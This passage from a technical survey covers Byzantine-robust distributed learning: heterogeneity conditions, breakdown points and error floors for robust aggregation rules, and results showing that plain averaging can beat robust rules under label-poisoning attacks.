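Suppose two honest workers fit the line y = xu, where u is the input, y is the label and x is the only parameter. The loss for one data point is $(xu-y)^2/2$, and its gradient is $(xu-y)u$. The first worker holds the point u = 1, y = 0, and the second holds u = 0, y = 1. Their gradients are x and 0, with mean x/2 and variance x²/4. The variance exceeds any fixed G² once x is large enough, so G-dissimilarity fails even for least-squares linear regression.

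The cause is a difference in curvature, as in the earlier example with the gradients x and 3x. The curvature of a least-squares loss is the average squared input, so two workers' losses differ in curvature whenever one holds larger inputs than the other.

Within the limited region of models that training visits, some G² always exists, but it can be too large to be useful. Allouah and colleagues estimated it for a linear classifier on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding a single digit. They measured the variance at 101 evenly spaced points between the best model without attackers and a remote model with every parameter equal to 10,000. Using the largest variance as G² gave a predicted error far larger than the one from (G,B)-dissimilarity. Both estimates are rough because the points all lie on one line, and such a remote end point favours (G,B)-dissimilarity.

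### What the two constants measure

The honest workers satisfy (G,B)-dissimilarity if, at every model x,

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla L_i(x)-\nabla L_H(x)\|^2\le G^2+B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(x)\|^2.$$

At the solution the honest gradient is zero and the last term vanishes, so G² must be at least the variance there. B² limits how fast the variance may grow as the honest gradient gets larger. In the two-worker example the variance x²/4 equals the squared mean gradient, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B² = 1. Setting B = 0 gives G-dissimilarity, and setting G = 0 gives the condition Karimireddy and colleagues used to remove the floor.

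The same workers can satisfy the condition with many pairs of constants. Suppose half of the honest workers have the gradient x − 1 and half have 3x + 1. The mean is 2x, the solution is x = 0, and the variance is (x + 1)². For any B² above 1/4, the smallest G² that works is

$$G^2=\frac{4B^2}{4B^2-1},$$

which is 2 for B² = 1/2, 1.33 for B² = 1 and 1.14 for B² = 2. It never falls below 1, the variance at the solution.

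For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues give a pair that always works. They assume that no honest worker's loss has a curvature above $L_{\max}$, and that the honest loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, under which the squared gradient is at least 2μ times the excess loss. Every strongly convex loss with constant μ satisfies it. With x* for the solution, the constants are

$$G^2=\frac{2}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla L_i(x^*)\|^2,\qquad B^2=\frac{2L_{\max}}{\mu}-1.$$

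The proof splits each worker's gradient into its value at x* and its change from that value. The squared length of a sum of two vectors is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths, which gives the factor 2 in both constants. Convexity and the limit on curvature bound the average squared change by $2L_{\max}$ times the excess loss, and by the PL inequality this is at most $L_{\max}/\mu$ times the squared length of the honest gradient. The −1 appears because the variance is the average squared length minus the squared length of the mean, which is the honest gradient.

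These constants suffice but need not be the smallest possible. In the example with x − 1 and 3x + 1, $L_{\max}$ is 3 and μ is 2, so the formulas give G² = 2 and B² = 2, although B² = 1/2 is enough for the same G². The formula for G² gives at most twice the smallest possible value, but the formula for B² can give a value much larger than necessary. It never gives less than 1, even if all honest workers hold the same data and B could be 0, and it gives 199 if $L_{\max}/\mu$ is 100.

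### A breakdown point below one half

Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee any finite error for all problems with given constants G > 0 and B unless

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

Below this breakdown point, no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss smaller than

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2.$$

The theorem holds even when the honest workers' losses are smooth and strongly convex, so the difficulty does not come from non-convexity. If the error is measured by the squared norm of the honest gradient, the factor 1/(8μ) becomes 1/4. When B = 0, the breakdown point is again one half, and the floor is the same as the one found earlier for G-dissimilarity.

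The table shows the effect of B² for ten workers. The last column is the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for two attackers.

| B² | Breakdown point | Most attackers allowed among ten | Factor for f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2/9 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1 | no guarantee |

A B² of 2 therefore triples the floor, raising the factor on the same multiple of G² from 1/3 to 1. At B² = 2.9 the factor is 10, and at B² = 3 two attackers are too many.

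### Why the solutions can move arbitrarily far apart

The proof again uses two situations with identical messages, but this time with three groups of quadratic losses, one much flatter than the others.

In an example with n = 10, f = 2, B² = 2 and G² = 9, workers 1 and 2 send the gradient 3(x − 4), workers 3 to 8 send x/3, and workers 9 and 10 send 3x. If workers 1 to 8 are honest, their mean gradient is x − 3 and the solution is x = 3. If workers 3 to 10 are honest, their mean gradient is x and the solution is x = 0. The best compromise is x = 1.5, where the honest loss is 1.125 above its minimum in both cases. This equals G²/8, the value the theorem gives for μ = 1.

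Both situations satisfy the condition. In the first, the variance of the honest gradients is $\tfrac43(x-4.5)^2$, which never exceeds $9+2(x-3)^2$. In the second, it is $\tfrac43x^2$, which never exceeds $2x^2$. If all the curvatures had to equal 1, the two solutions could be at most 1.73 apart for the same $G^2$, and the floor would be 0.375.

The difference comes from the six flat losses. Their minimum is at 0 in both situations, but their gradients are so small that two steep losses can move the solution most of the way to their own minimum. Suppose the six losses are completely flat, so their gradients are always zero, while workers 1 and 2 send 4(x − z) and workers 9 and 10 send 4x. If workers 1 to 8 are honest, their mean gradient is x − z and their variance is 3(x − z)², which satisfies the condition for every z with B² = 3 and G = 0. The solution is then z, whereas it is 0 if workers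 3 to 10 are honest, so the two solutions can be arbitrarily far apart.

For general n and f, suppose f of the n − f honest workers supply the whole gradient and the others send zero. The variance is then (n − 2f)/f times the squared mean. The condition permits this, however far apart the solutions are, if B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). The redundancy example, in which six honest workers had no information about the parameter, was a case of this kind.

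The published proof keeps a small curvature 1/K in the flat losses and sets the squared distance z² proportional to K. Above the breakdown point, K can grow without limit, and the error grows with it. Below the breakdown point, the condition bounds K and therefore z.

### A guarantee of the same form

Allouah and colleagues also showed that robust gradient descent comes close to these limits. In the setting of their earlier theorem for exact gradients, if κB² < 1, then

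$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla L_H(x_t)\|^2\le\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}+\frac{2\ell\Delta}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T},$$

where Δ is again the excess loss at the start. The argument is the one for G-dissimilarity with a single change. The squared aggregation error in a round can now reach κG² + κB² times the squared honest gradient. The second part moves to the left side of the inequality and leaves the factor 1 − κB² there.

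With the smallest possible coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²), and the first term becomes four times the lower bound, but no known rule has exactly this coefficient. Rules with nearest-neighbour mixing have a coefficient of the same order, so they match the order of the lower bound but have a lower guaranteed breakdown point. For two attackers among ten workers, the trimmed mean's proven coefficient of 2.67 requires B² below 0.375, while the smallest possible coefficient would require only B² below 3. A rule may do better in practice than its proven coefficient suggests.

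Many pairs of G² and B² describe the same workers, and the pair that makes the first term smallest gives the best guarantee. For the gradients x − 1 and 3x + 1 and the ideal κ of 1/3, the first term is 0.8 with B² = 1/2, 0.67 with B² = 1 and 1.14 with B² = 2. The pair from the general formulas for convex losses gives a first term of 2.

Those formulas also give a guarantee in terms of curvature. If κ(3L_max/μ − 1) is at most 1, the excess loss of gradient descent settles at no more than 3κ/μ times the average squared norm of the honest workers' gradients at the solution. When $L_{\max}/\mu=10$, the condition requires κ to be at most 1/29, so even an ideal rule could tolerate only one attacker among 31 workers.

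The factor 1 − κB² appears in the second term as well, so attackers also seem to slow training down. For losses that satisfy the PL inequality, the starting error shrinks as

$$e^{-\frac{\mu}{\ell}(1-\kappa B^2)\,T}.$$

With κ = 1/3 and B² = 2, the guarantee requires three times as many steps as it would without attackers. Allouah and colleagues also saw slower training in their experiments, and left open whether every robust method must slow training.

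### Tests on digits and on least squares

The breakdown experiment used the linear classifier on MNIST. Ten honest workers held one digit each, and between one and nine Byzantine workers sent gradients with the sign flipped. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum, one of two medians, or the trimmed mean. All four combinations failed consistently once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine (four or more attackers here), although the older theory allowed nine.

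A breakdown at one quarter corresponds to B² = 2, but the experiment did not measure B² independently. It also tested only one attack, and its rules had coefficients above the ideal, so a better rule might tolerate a larger fraction of attackers on the same data. The simplified digit example from earlier, with B² = 9, has a breakdown point of 1/11, which one attacker beside ten honest workers would reach. The tested rules tolerated more than that, perhaps because real gradients for different digits overlap.

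The other experiments fitted least-squares models to mg, a small public regression dataset, with one data point per honest worker. With seven honest workers and three attackers, training with nearest-neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean succeeded under four attacks, including mimic and A Little Is Enough. G-dissimilarity does not hold for least squares, so it cannot explain this result.

A larger run compared predicted with measured error for 20 honest workers and 1 to 19 attackers. The prediction followed the measurements well when attackers were few. When attackers made up more than a quarter of the workers, it exceeded the loss of the untrained model and was therefore uninformative, although the two curves still had similar shapes on a logarithmic scale. Allouah and colleagues attribute the gap to loose constants in the proof. The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because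 they estimated κ from the same kind of runs instead of using the proven value. Their estimate was the largest ratio of squared aggregation error to honest variance at any step under any attack.

### Random batches and a floor for every coefficient

Ruan and colleagues extended the analysis in 2026 to workers that use random batches with noise variance at most σ². If workers send plain gradients, the permanent part of the bound on the squared honest gradient is of the order of

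$$\frac{\kappa\,(G^2+\sigma^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

If they send momentum, σ² drops out and only the G² part remains. Momentum does not change the rate of convergence, which is $1/\sqrt T$ for general smooth losses and 1/T under the PL inequality. (One formula that summarises the result with momentum has G and B the wrong way round, but the theorems are correct.)

Ruan and colleagues also proved that both floors are tight for any κ with κB² < 1. They construct a problem and an aggregation rule with coefficient κ on which training ends with an error of this order. A short calculation shows where the expression comes from. Suppose the rule's error always points against the honest gradient g and is as large as κ permits. Training stops where the error cancels the gradient:

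$$\|g\|^2=\kappa\,(G^2+B^2\|g\|^2),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|g\|^2=\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

If κB² is 1 or more, the error can cancel the gradient at every model, and training never starts.

When κ is well above f/(n − 2f), this floor is higher than Allouah and colleagues' lower bound. But like Shi and colleagues' bound, it applies to the worst rule with a given κ, not to every algorithm.

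The experiments separated the two sources of error on MNIST with 17 workers and no attackers. With very different data and batches of 64, momentum made almost no difference, and every robust rule did worse than plain averaging. With similar data and batches of a single image, robust rules that used momentum matched plain averaging, while those without it did much worse. When four of the 17 workers attacked and both sources of error were present, momentum reduced the error under each of three attacks, but the error was still higher than with an average over the honest workers alone.

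### Similar curvature and faster training

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, treat the output of a robust rule as an inaccurate gradient. Its squared error is at most κG² + κB²‖∇L_H(x)‖², where the first term is absolute and the second is relative to the size of the true gradient. Optimisation theory already has many results for gradients with errors of this form. One of them, applied without changes, gives gradient descent an error floor of the optimal order, even though the analysis ignores which workers sent what.

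They also give another way to bound B². The Hessian of a loss is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes its curvature in every direction. If all honest losses are convex and the Hessians of any two of them differ by at most D, then (G,B)-dissimilarity holds with

$$B^2=\frac{2D^2}{\mu^2}$$

and the same G² as in the convex formula above. In the running example all curvatures are equal, so D = 0 and B = 0, whereas the formula based on $L_{\max}$ gives B² = 1. Suppose μ = 1 and $L_{\max}=100$. If D = 2, the new formula gives B² = 8 and a breakdown point of 1/10, compared with 199 and 1/201 from the old one. If D = 100 it gives 20,000, and the old formula is far better. The new bound therefore helps when workers' inputs are distributed alike and mainly their labels differ.

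Similar curvature can also reduce the number of rounds. In one of Gaucher and colleagues' methods, the server has a substitute for the honest loss, such as the loss of one worker that it trusts. In each round it corrects the substitute with the aggregated gradient and minimises the result without further messages. Training takes on the order of D/μ rounds instead of ℓ/μ. Unlike most of this literature, the method assumes that the server knows at least one honest worker or holds suitable data of its own.

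Another method uses acceleration. Shi and colleagues had already combined acceleration with robust rules, but only under G-dissimilarity. Gaucher and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues' original analysis contained an error and held only for a bounded condition number, and that a corrected version was not yet public.

Their method covers (G,B)-dissimilarity and keeps the error floor at the optimal order, but κB² must be at most about $1/\sqrt c$ instead of 1, where c = ℓ/μ is the condition number. Ignoring constants, if c = 10,000 and κB² is at most about 0.01, acceleration reduces the number of rounds from the order of 10,000 to the order of 100. In the worst case B² grows in proportion to c, and the tolerated share of attackers falls from the order of 1/c with plain gradient descent to $1/c^{1.5}$ with acceleration. Earlier analyses of acceleration required a share of 1/c² or less,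 so the limit may come from the proofs. In tests of a linear classifier on MNIST, the accelerated methods were much faster than gradient descent but failed with fewer attackers.

### Losses whose curvature has no limit

All the results so far assume that the curvature of the honest loss has an upper limit ℓ. The loss x⁴ has no such limit, since its second derivative is 12x². *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) allows the curvature to grow with the gradient, up to $L_0+L_1\|\nabla L_i(x)\|$. The loss x⁴ satisfies this bound with $L_0=16$ and $L_1=1$. Workers send momentum, and the server divides the aggregate by its length before each step, so every step has a length chosen in advance, however steep the loss is.

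The smallest expected length of the honest gradient over T rounds is at most 4κ′G plus terms that fall as $T^{-1/4}$. This is equivalent to a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ for the squared length, as in the other stochastic results. The analysis relaxes the condition on curvature but keeps the one on differences between workers, G-dissimilarity.

The coefficient κ′ also has a different definition. It compares the error itself, not its square, with the average distance of the honest vectors from their mean. If n − f workers send 0 and f send 1, the argument that gave the smallest κ now gives

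$$\kappa'\ge\frac{n-f}{2(n-2f)}.$$

This is above 1/2 no matter how rare the attackers are. With one attacker among 1,000 workers, the guarantee still allows a gradient of length 2G, whereas the floor for a good rule under the squared definition is close to zero.

Bolatov and colleagues report that normalised steps withstood attacks better than momentum without normalisation on MNIST, a synthetic loss and a small language model. One of the four attacks is called mimic, but its Byzantine workers behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send the honest mean multiplied by −2, so the experiments do not test the copying attack.

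### Where G and B come from in regression

The other analyses take G and B as given. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) derives them from the data for regression with squared error. Each honest worker i has its own true parameters $x_i^*$, its labels are generated from those parameters with random noise, and it draws τ fresh examples each round. All workers' inputs have the same covariance, scaled to the identity matrix.

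For linear regression, G² is then of the order of the average squared distance between two honest workers' true parameters, plus a label-noise term that falls as 1/τ. B² also falls as 1/τ, apart from logarithmic factors and the size of the inputs. For example, suppose each input is 0 or √2 with equal probability, and all honest workers have the same true parameter and no label noise. Worker i's gradient is $2m_i(x-x^*)$, where $m_i$ is the average squared input in its batch. The values $m_i$ have mean 1 and variance 1/τ, so the variance of the gradients is about 1/τ times the square of their mean. B² is therefore about 1 for single examples and 0.01 for batches of 100.

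A server with any fixed κ can therefore meet the condition κB² < 1 by using larger batches. Toso and colleagues present this as replacing the limit on κ with a minimum batch size, which grows in proportion to κ once κ is above about 1. The final error still contains a term equal to κ times the distance between the workers' true parameters, and larger batches do not reduce that term.

This is consistent with the lower breakdown point. When all workers' inputs have the same covariance, their exact losses have the same curvature, so B is zero before any sampling noise. The assumption rules out the differences in scale that the construction of Allouah and colleagues depends on, as well as the least-squares counterexample, whose workers hold the inputs 1 and 0. Workers could rescale their inputs to meet the assumption, but if each needed a different rescaling, they would no longer be fitting the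 same parameters.

Toso and colleagues obtain a similar result for nonlinear regression, assuming a common input distribution, bounded derivatives and the PL inequality. The required batch size grows with the number of parameters, so a network with a million parameters could need batches of millions of examples. Real workers also reuse a fixed dataset, a case Toso and colleagues leave to future work.

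### Whether attackers must slow training

None of the four papers settles the question that Allouah and colleagues left open. Ruan and colleagues' upper bounds still contain the factor 1 − κB² in the terms that shrink with training, and their lower bounds apply only to the floor. Gaucher and colleagues' bound for gradient descent also contains this factor. In Toso and colleagues' regression problem, the slowdown is reduced to a constant factor, but only because large batches make κB² small. The slowdown cannot arise in Bolatov and colleagues' setting, where B = 0.

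It is easy to construct an example in which one particular rule slows training. Suppose G = 0 and the rule's error again points against the honest gradient, with the largest size that κ permits. The aggregate is then $1-\sqrt{\kappa}\,B$ times the honest gradient. For κ = 1/3 and B² = 2 this factor is 0.18, so every step has less than a fifth of its intended length. Steps five times as long would compensate, but in any round where the rule was accurate, they would overshoot in the directions where the loss curves most. A proof that the slowdown is unavoidable would have to show that no algorithm can distinguish these two cases.

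## 2024 to 2026: when attackers can only corrupt labels, plain averaging can do better

Robust rules guard against attackers who can send any message. Peng, Li and Ling, in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024), argue that this is too cautious for many real attackers. Someone who wants to spoil an organisation's spam filter can mark spam as ordinary mail, but the software still computes and sends the gradient correctly. In such an attack, called label poisoning, the workers follow the protocol on data with false labels. Their gradients can then differ from honest ones only by a limited amount, and plain averaging can be the better rule.

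### How far a false label can move a gradient

Peng and colleagues prove the limit for softmax regression, a linear classifier that turns a score for each class into a probability. For an example with features a (such as pixel values) and label b, the gradient with respect to the weights of class k is

$$(p_k-\mathbf 1\{b=k\})\,a,$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability for class k and the second term is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. A false label leaves every $p_k$ unchanged and only moves the 1 to another class. This changes the gradient by a in one block of weights and by −a in another, a total distance of $\sqrt2\,\|a\|$ at any model.

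The analysis uses two quantities. The heterogeneity ξ is the largest distance, at any model, between an honest worker's exact gradient and the honest mean. The disturbance A is the same distance for the poisoned workers, whose losses on false labels are $\tilde L_j$:

$$\|\nabla L_i(x)-\nabla L_H(x)\|\le \xi \;\;(i\in H),\qquad \|\nabla \tilde L_j(x)-\nabla L_H(x)\|\le A\;\;(j\notin H).$$

G² averages over the honest workers, whereas ξ depends on the most unusual one, so ξ is at least the smallest valid G.

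When honest workers hold similar data, ξ is small but A may be large. When each class appears at only one worker, ξ is large too. With ten classes, nine honest workers and features of similar size at all workers, the proven bounds imply that A is at most about eight times ξ. In the experiments, A and ξ were close.

### Error bounds for the mean and for robust rules

The average of all n messages differs from the honest mean by

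$$\frac1n\sum_{j\notin H}(\tilde g_j-\bar g),$$

which has a length of at most (f/n)A. The shift under the mimic attack has the same form. For robust rules, Peng and colleagues define a coefficient ρ, such that the error is at most ρ times the largest honest deviation and therefore at most ρξ. No rule can have a ρ below f/(n − 2f), or below 1 if that is smaller.

With exact gradients and T steps of size γ ≤ 1/ℓ, the final squared honest gradient is at most

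$$\frac{8\Delta}{\gamma T}+10\rho^2\xi^2\ \text{ (robust rule)},\qquad \frac{8\Delta}{\gamma T}+10\Big(\frac fn\Big)^2A^2\ \text{ (mean)}.$$

The mean has the better guarantee if A is below (ρn/f)ξ. For n = 10 and f = 2, the smallest possible ρ is 1/3, so the mean's guarantee is better if A is below 1.67ξ. If A = ξ, the permanent term is 0.4ξ² for the mean and 1.11ξ² for an ideal robust rule. The mean's bound also holds without an honest majority.

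Peng and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better when A is at most of the order of ξ. Suppose eight workers' examples all have label 1 and the other two workers' examples have label 2. Either the two are poisoned, or they are honest and two of the eight are poisoned. The honest gradients in these two indistinguishable cases differ by an amount proportional to (f/n)min(A, ξ). This gives a floor of

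$$\frac18\Big(\frac fn\Big)^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$$

for any algorithm whose output does not depend on which workers are honest. It agrees with the general floor of order (f/n)G², because G² is about (f/n)ξ² when f honest workers differ from the rest. If A is much larger than ξ, the mean's bound exceeds this floor by a factor of the order of (A/ξ)².

The longer version by Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proves permanent terms of the same order for workers that send momentum computed from random batches. For n = 10 and f = 2, the bound is 0.04ξ² for the mean, 0.11ξ² for the trimmed mean and 0.2ξ² for centred clipping, ignoring constants and taking A to be of the order of ξ.

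### Cases in which the mean wins and loses

Suppose the model is a single number x that predicts whether a message is spam (1) or not (0), with squared loss. Each worker's gradient is then x minus the share of its messages labelled as spam. Of eight honest workers, five hold only ordinary mail and three hold only spam, so the x that minimizes their average loss is 3/8, or 0.375. Two poisoned workers also hold spam but label it as ordinary.

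The server receives seven shares of 0 and three of 1. Plain averaging settles at 0.3, an error of 0.075, while the trimmed mean settles at 0.17, an error of 0.21. The median and Krum settle at 0, so they never predict spam. Here ξ is 0.625 and A is 0.375.

Now suppose all workers receive similar mail. Four honest workers have a spam share of 0.1 and four have 0.2, so the honest solution is 0.15. Two poisoned workers flip every label and report 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.29, an error of 0.14, compared with 0.05 for the median and 0.02 for the trimmed mean. A is now 15 times ξ.

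Comparing A with ξ can also mislead, because ξ depends on a single honest worker. False labels could produce the same messages as in the earlier example with 100 workers, where 20 attackers copied the only unusual honest worker. A and ξ would then be equal, but the median would be far closer to the honest mean than the average would. Averaging matches the floor for the worst problem with a given ξ, but a robust rule can do far better when unusual honest workers are rare.

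### Tests with flipped labels

Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression and a small two-layer network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. One of the ten workers was poisoned. It either changed each label b to 9 − b or chose the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. The experiments compared the mean with the trimmed mean, centred clipping, FABA and LFighter. FABA repeatedly discards the vector farthest from the average of those that remain, and LFighter clusters the gradients and discards the cluster that looks poisoned.

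With identically distributed data, most rules came close to training without an attack, though the mean was visibly worse than the others in softmax regression. When each worker held one class, the mean was best on all three tasks, and the trimmed mean failed on the two neural networks. No rule matched training without an attack in this split, partly because only the poisoned worker held its class, so even a rule that ignored that worker completely could reach only about 90 per cent accuracy. The mean generally stayed ahead in this split with two or three poisoned workers.

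Another test on MNIST varied how much the workers' data differed and how many labels the poisoned worker flipped. A lower split parameter means the data differ more. The table gives the two-layer network's accuracy in per cent for some of the settings.

| Split parameter | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all | 94.15 | 93.82 | 94.23 | 94.37 | 93.71 |
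| 0.1 | all | 83.27 | 83.05 | 94.26 | 94.49 | 80.54 |
| 0.03 | 80% | 91.59 | 86.79 | 80.19 | 83.13 | 78.69 |
| 0.03 | all | 83.12 | 81.52 | 74.37 | 93.96 | 75.14 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.56 | 91.64 | 86.78 | 86.81 | 80.08 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.05 | 82.78 | 77.31 | 81.62 | 72.58 |

The mean was best in 21 of the 36 settings tested, including all six with the greatest difference between workers' data. Six of the 21 had no flipped labels, so the mean won those only because the other rules gave up accuracy for robustness they did not need. The last two rows suggest that this loss of accuracy also explains much of the mean's lead under attack. Flipping every label lowered the mean's accuracy by 9.5 points, at least as much as it lowered any other rule's, but the mean started from a higher accuracy.

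When workers' data differed moderately, the mean could do much worse than other methods. With a split parameter of 0.1 and a poisoned worker that flipped all its labels, it finished 11 points behind FABA and LFighter. Both did better in that case than when the worker flipped only 60 per cent of its labels, probably because a worker with only false labels is easier to recognise. The published table doesn't include the spread between runs, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little.

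Without a central server, the mean can have a larger advantage. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which each worker combines its model with those of its neighbours. The error of robust rules depends on the largest share of poisoned workers in any honest worker's neighbourhood, while the error of a suitably weighted mean depends on their share in the whole network. In one test network, a tenth of all workers were poisoned, but some honest workers received a third of their models from poisoned workers. Ignoring constants, the bound on the squared error is then 11 times as large for robust rules. In that network, the weighted mean was best when each worker held different classes, but robust rules still did better when the data were identically distributed.

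### When label poisoning is the wrong assumption

All these results for the mean require A to be bounded, so a single worker that sends arbitrary vectors removes the guarantee. The server receives only messages, so it usually can't distinguish a worker with false labels from one running altered software.

Workers that compute their gradients correctly can still cause large disturbances if they corrupt the inputs as well as the labels. In softmax regression, an example's gradient is at most twice as long as its feature vector, so multiplying the pixel values by 1,000 raises this limit 1,000-fold.

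Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, studied attackers that can replace their whole datasets but must follow the protocol. For smooth losses that satisfy the PL inequality, they proved that the excess loss is at least of the order of (f/n)G²/μ. Momentum with the trimmed mean reaches this order even against Byzantine workers. Robust rules are therefore not too cautious against arbitrary false data, because no method can guarantee a lower order of error even under this weaker attack.

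They also studied poison spread thinly over all workers. If b of each worker's m examples are false and f workers are fully poisoned, the best achievable error is of the order of

$$\frac fn\,\frac{G^2}{\mu}+\frac bm\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

Heterogeneity increases only the first term. When workers' data differ greatly, a few fully poisoned workers therefore do more harm than the same number of false examples spread across all workers.

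Label attacks can also be more sophisticated than flipping b to 9 − b. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes an attacker that chooses which labels to flip in each training round, within a fixed budget. Its examples of attackers who could corrupt only labels include an employee at a data provider and a group of crowd workers. The mean's bound covers such attacks as long as A has a limit, but Peng and colleagues tested only the two simple kinds of flipping.

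### Performance on new data

The floors for Byzantine workers and for workers with arbitrary false data have the same order, but the two kinds of attack can affect performance on new data differently. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) bounds the generalisation error, the difference between the loss on new data and on the training data. The bounds use uniform stability, the largest change in the loss on any example when one training example of one honest worker changes.

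Their main results concern SMEA, a rule that averages the n − f gradients with the least spread. Suppose the losses are convex and smooth, no gradient is longer than C, and each honest worker has m examples. After T steps of size γ, the stability bound is

$$2\gamma C^2T\left(\sqrt\kappa+\frac{1}{(n-f)m}\right)\ \text{ (Byzantine)},\qquad 2\gamma C^2T\left(\frac{f}{n-f}+\frac{1}{(n-f)m}\right)\ \text{ (poisoned data)}.$$

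Here κ compares the squared error with the largest eigenvalue of the honest gradients' covariance matrix rather than with their variance. More data per worker shrinks the last term in each bracket but not the term that attackers add. Boudou and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for poisoned data. For Byzantine workers, they prove that the instability is at least of order $\gamma C^2T\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ if f is at least n/3.

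The proof for Byzantine workers relies on their ability to react to what they see. Suppose n = 10, f = 4 and the loss on an example z is zx, so the gradient is z. Three honest workers hold only examples with z = 1, and three hold only examples with z = −1. The four attackers send 2.06. In one dimension, SMEA averages the set of six values with the smallest variance. Here that set contains the attackers' four values and two of the 1s, so SMEA returns 1.71.

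If one example of an honest worker changes from 1 to 0, the attackers notice the slightly different message and send an enormous number instead. SMEA then excludes them and returns the average of the six honest values, which is almost 0. After T rounds, this one example has moved the model by 1.71γT. Poisoned workers cannot do this, because they fix their datasets in advance and their gradients obey the limit C = 1. They can separate the models trained with and without the change by at most 1.33γT, plus a term that shrinks as m grows.

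For f ≥ n/3, Boudou and colleagues construct cases in which the generalisation error under a Byzantine attack exceeds that under any data poisoning by a factor of the order of $(n-f)/\sqrt{f(n-2f)}$. This expression equals 2 at f = n/3 and about 5 for 49 attackers among 100 workers. When they tested the construction numerically with 15 workers, the Byzantine attack did more harm for every f from 1 to 7. It is still not known whether the gap is more than a constant factor when f < n/3.

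These results give another reason to prefer the mean when workers can only corrupt labels. If the losses remain convex and smooth, averaging is ordinary gradient descent on n fixed losses, so the classical stability bound $2\gamma C^2T/(nm)$ applies. With n = 10, f = 2 and m = 1,000, the factor multiplying $2\gamma C^2T$ is 0.0001 for the mean and 0.25 for SMEA. Stability does not remove the training error of order (f/n)A, so the model can still be wrong.

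Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to rule out Byzantine behaviour. A worker could prove that its inputs lie in an allowed range and that its updates come from a dataset it committed to in advance, without revealing the data. For softmax regression, the range check would also limit A. A worker could still commit to false labels, so the server would still have to choose between the mean and a robust rule based on how much the honest workers' data differ.
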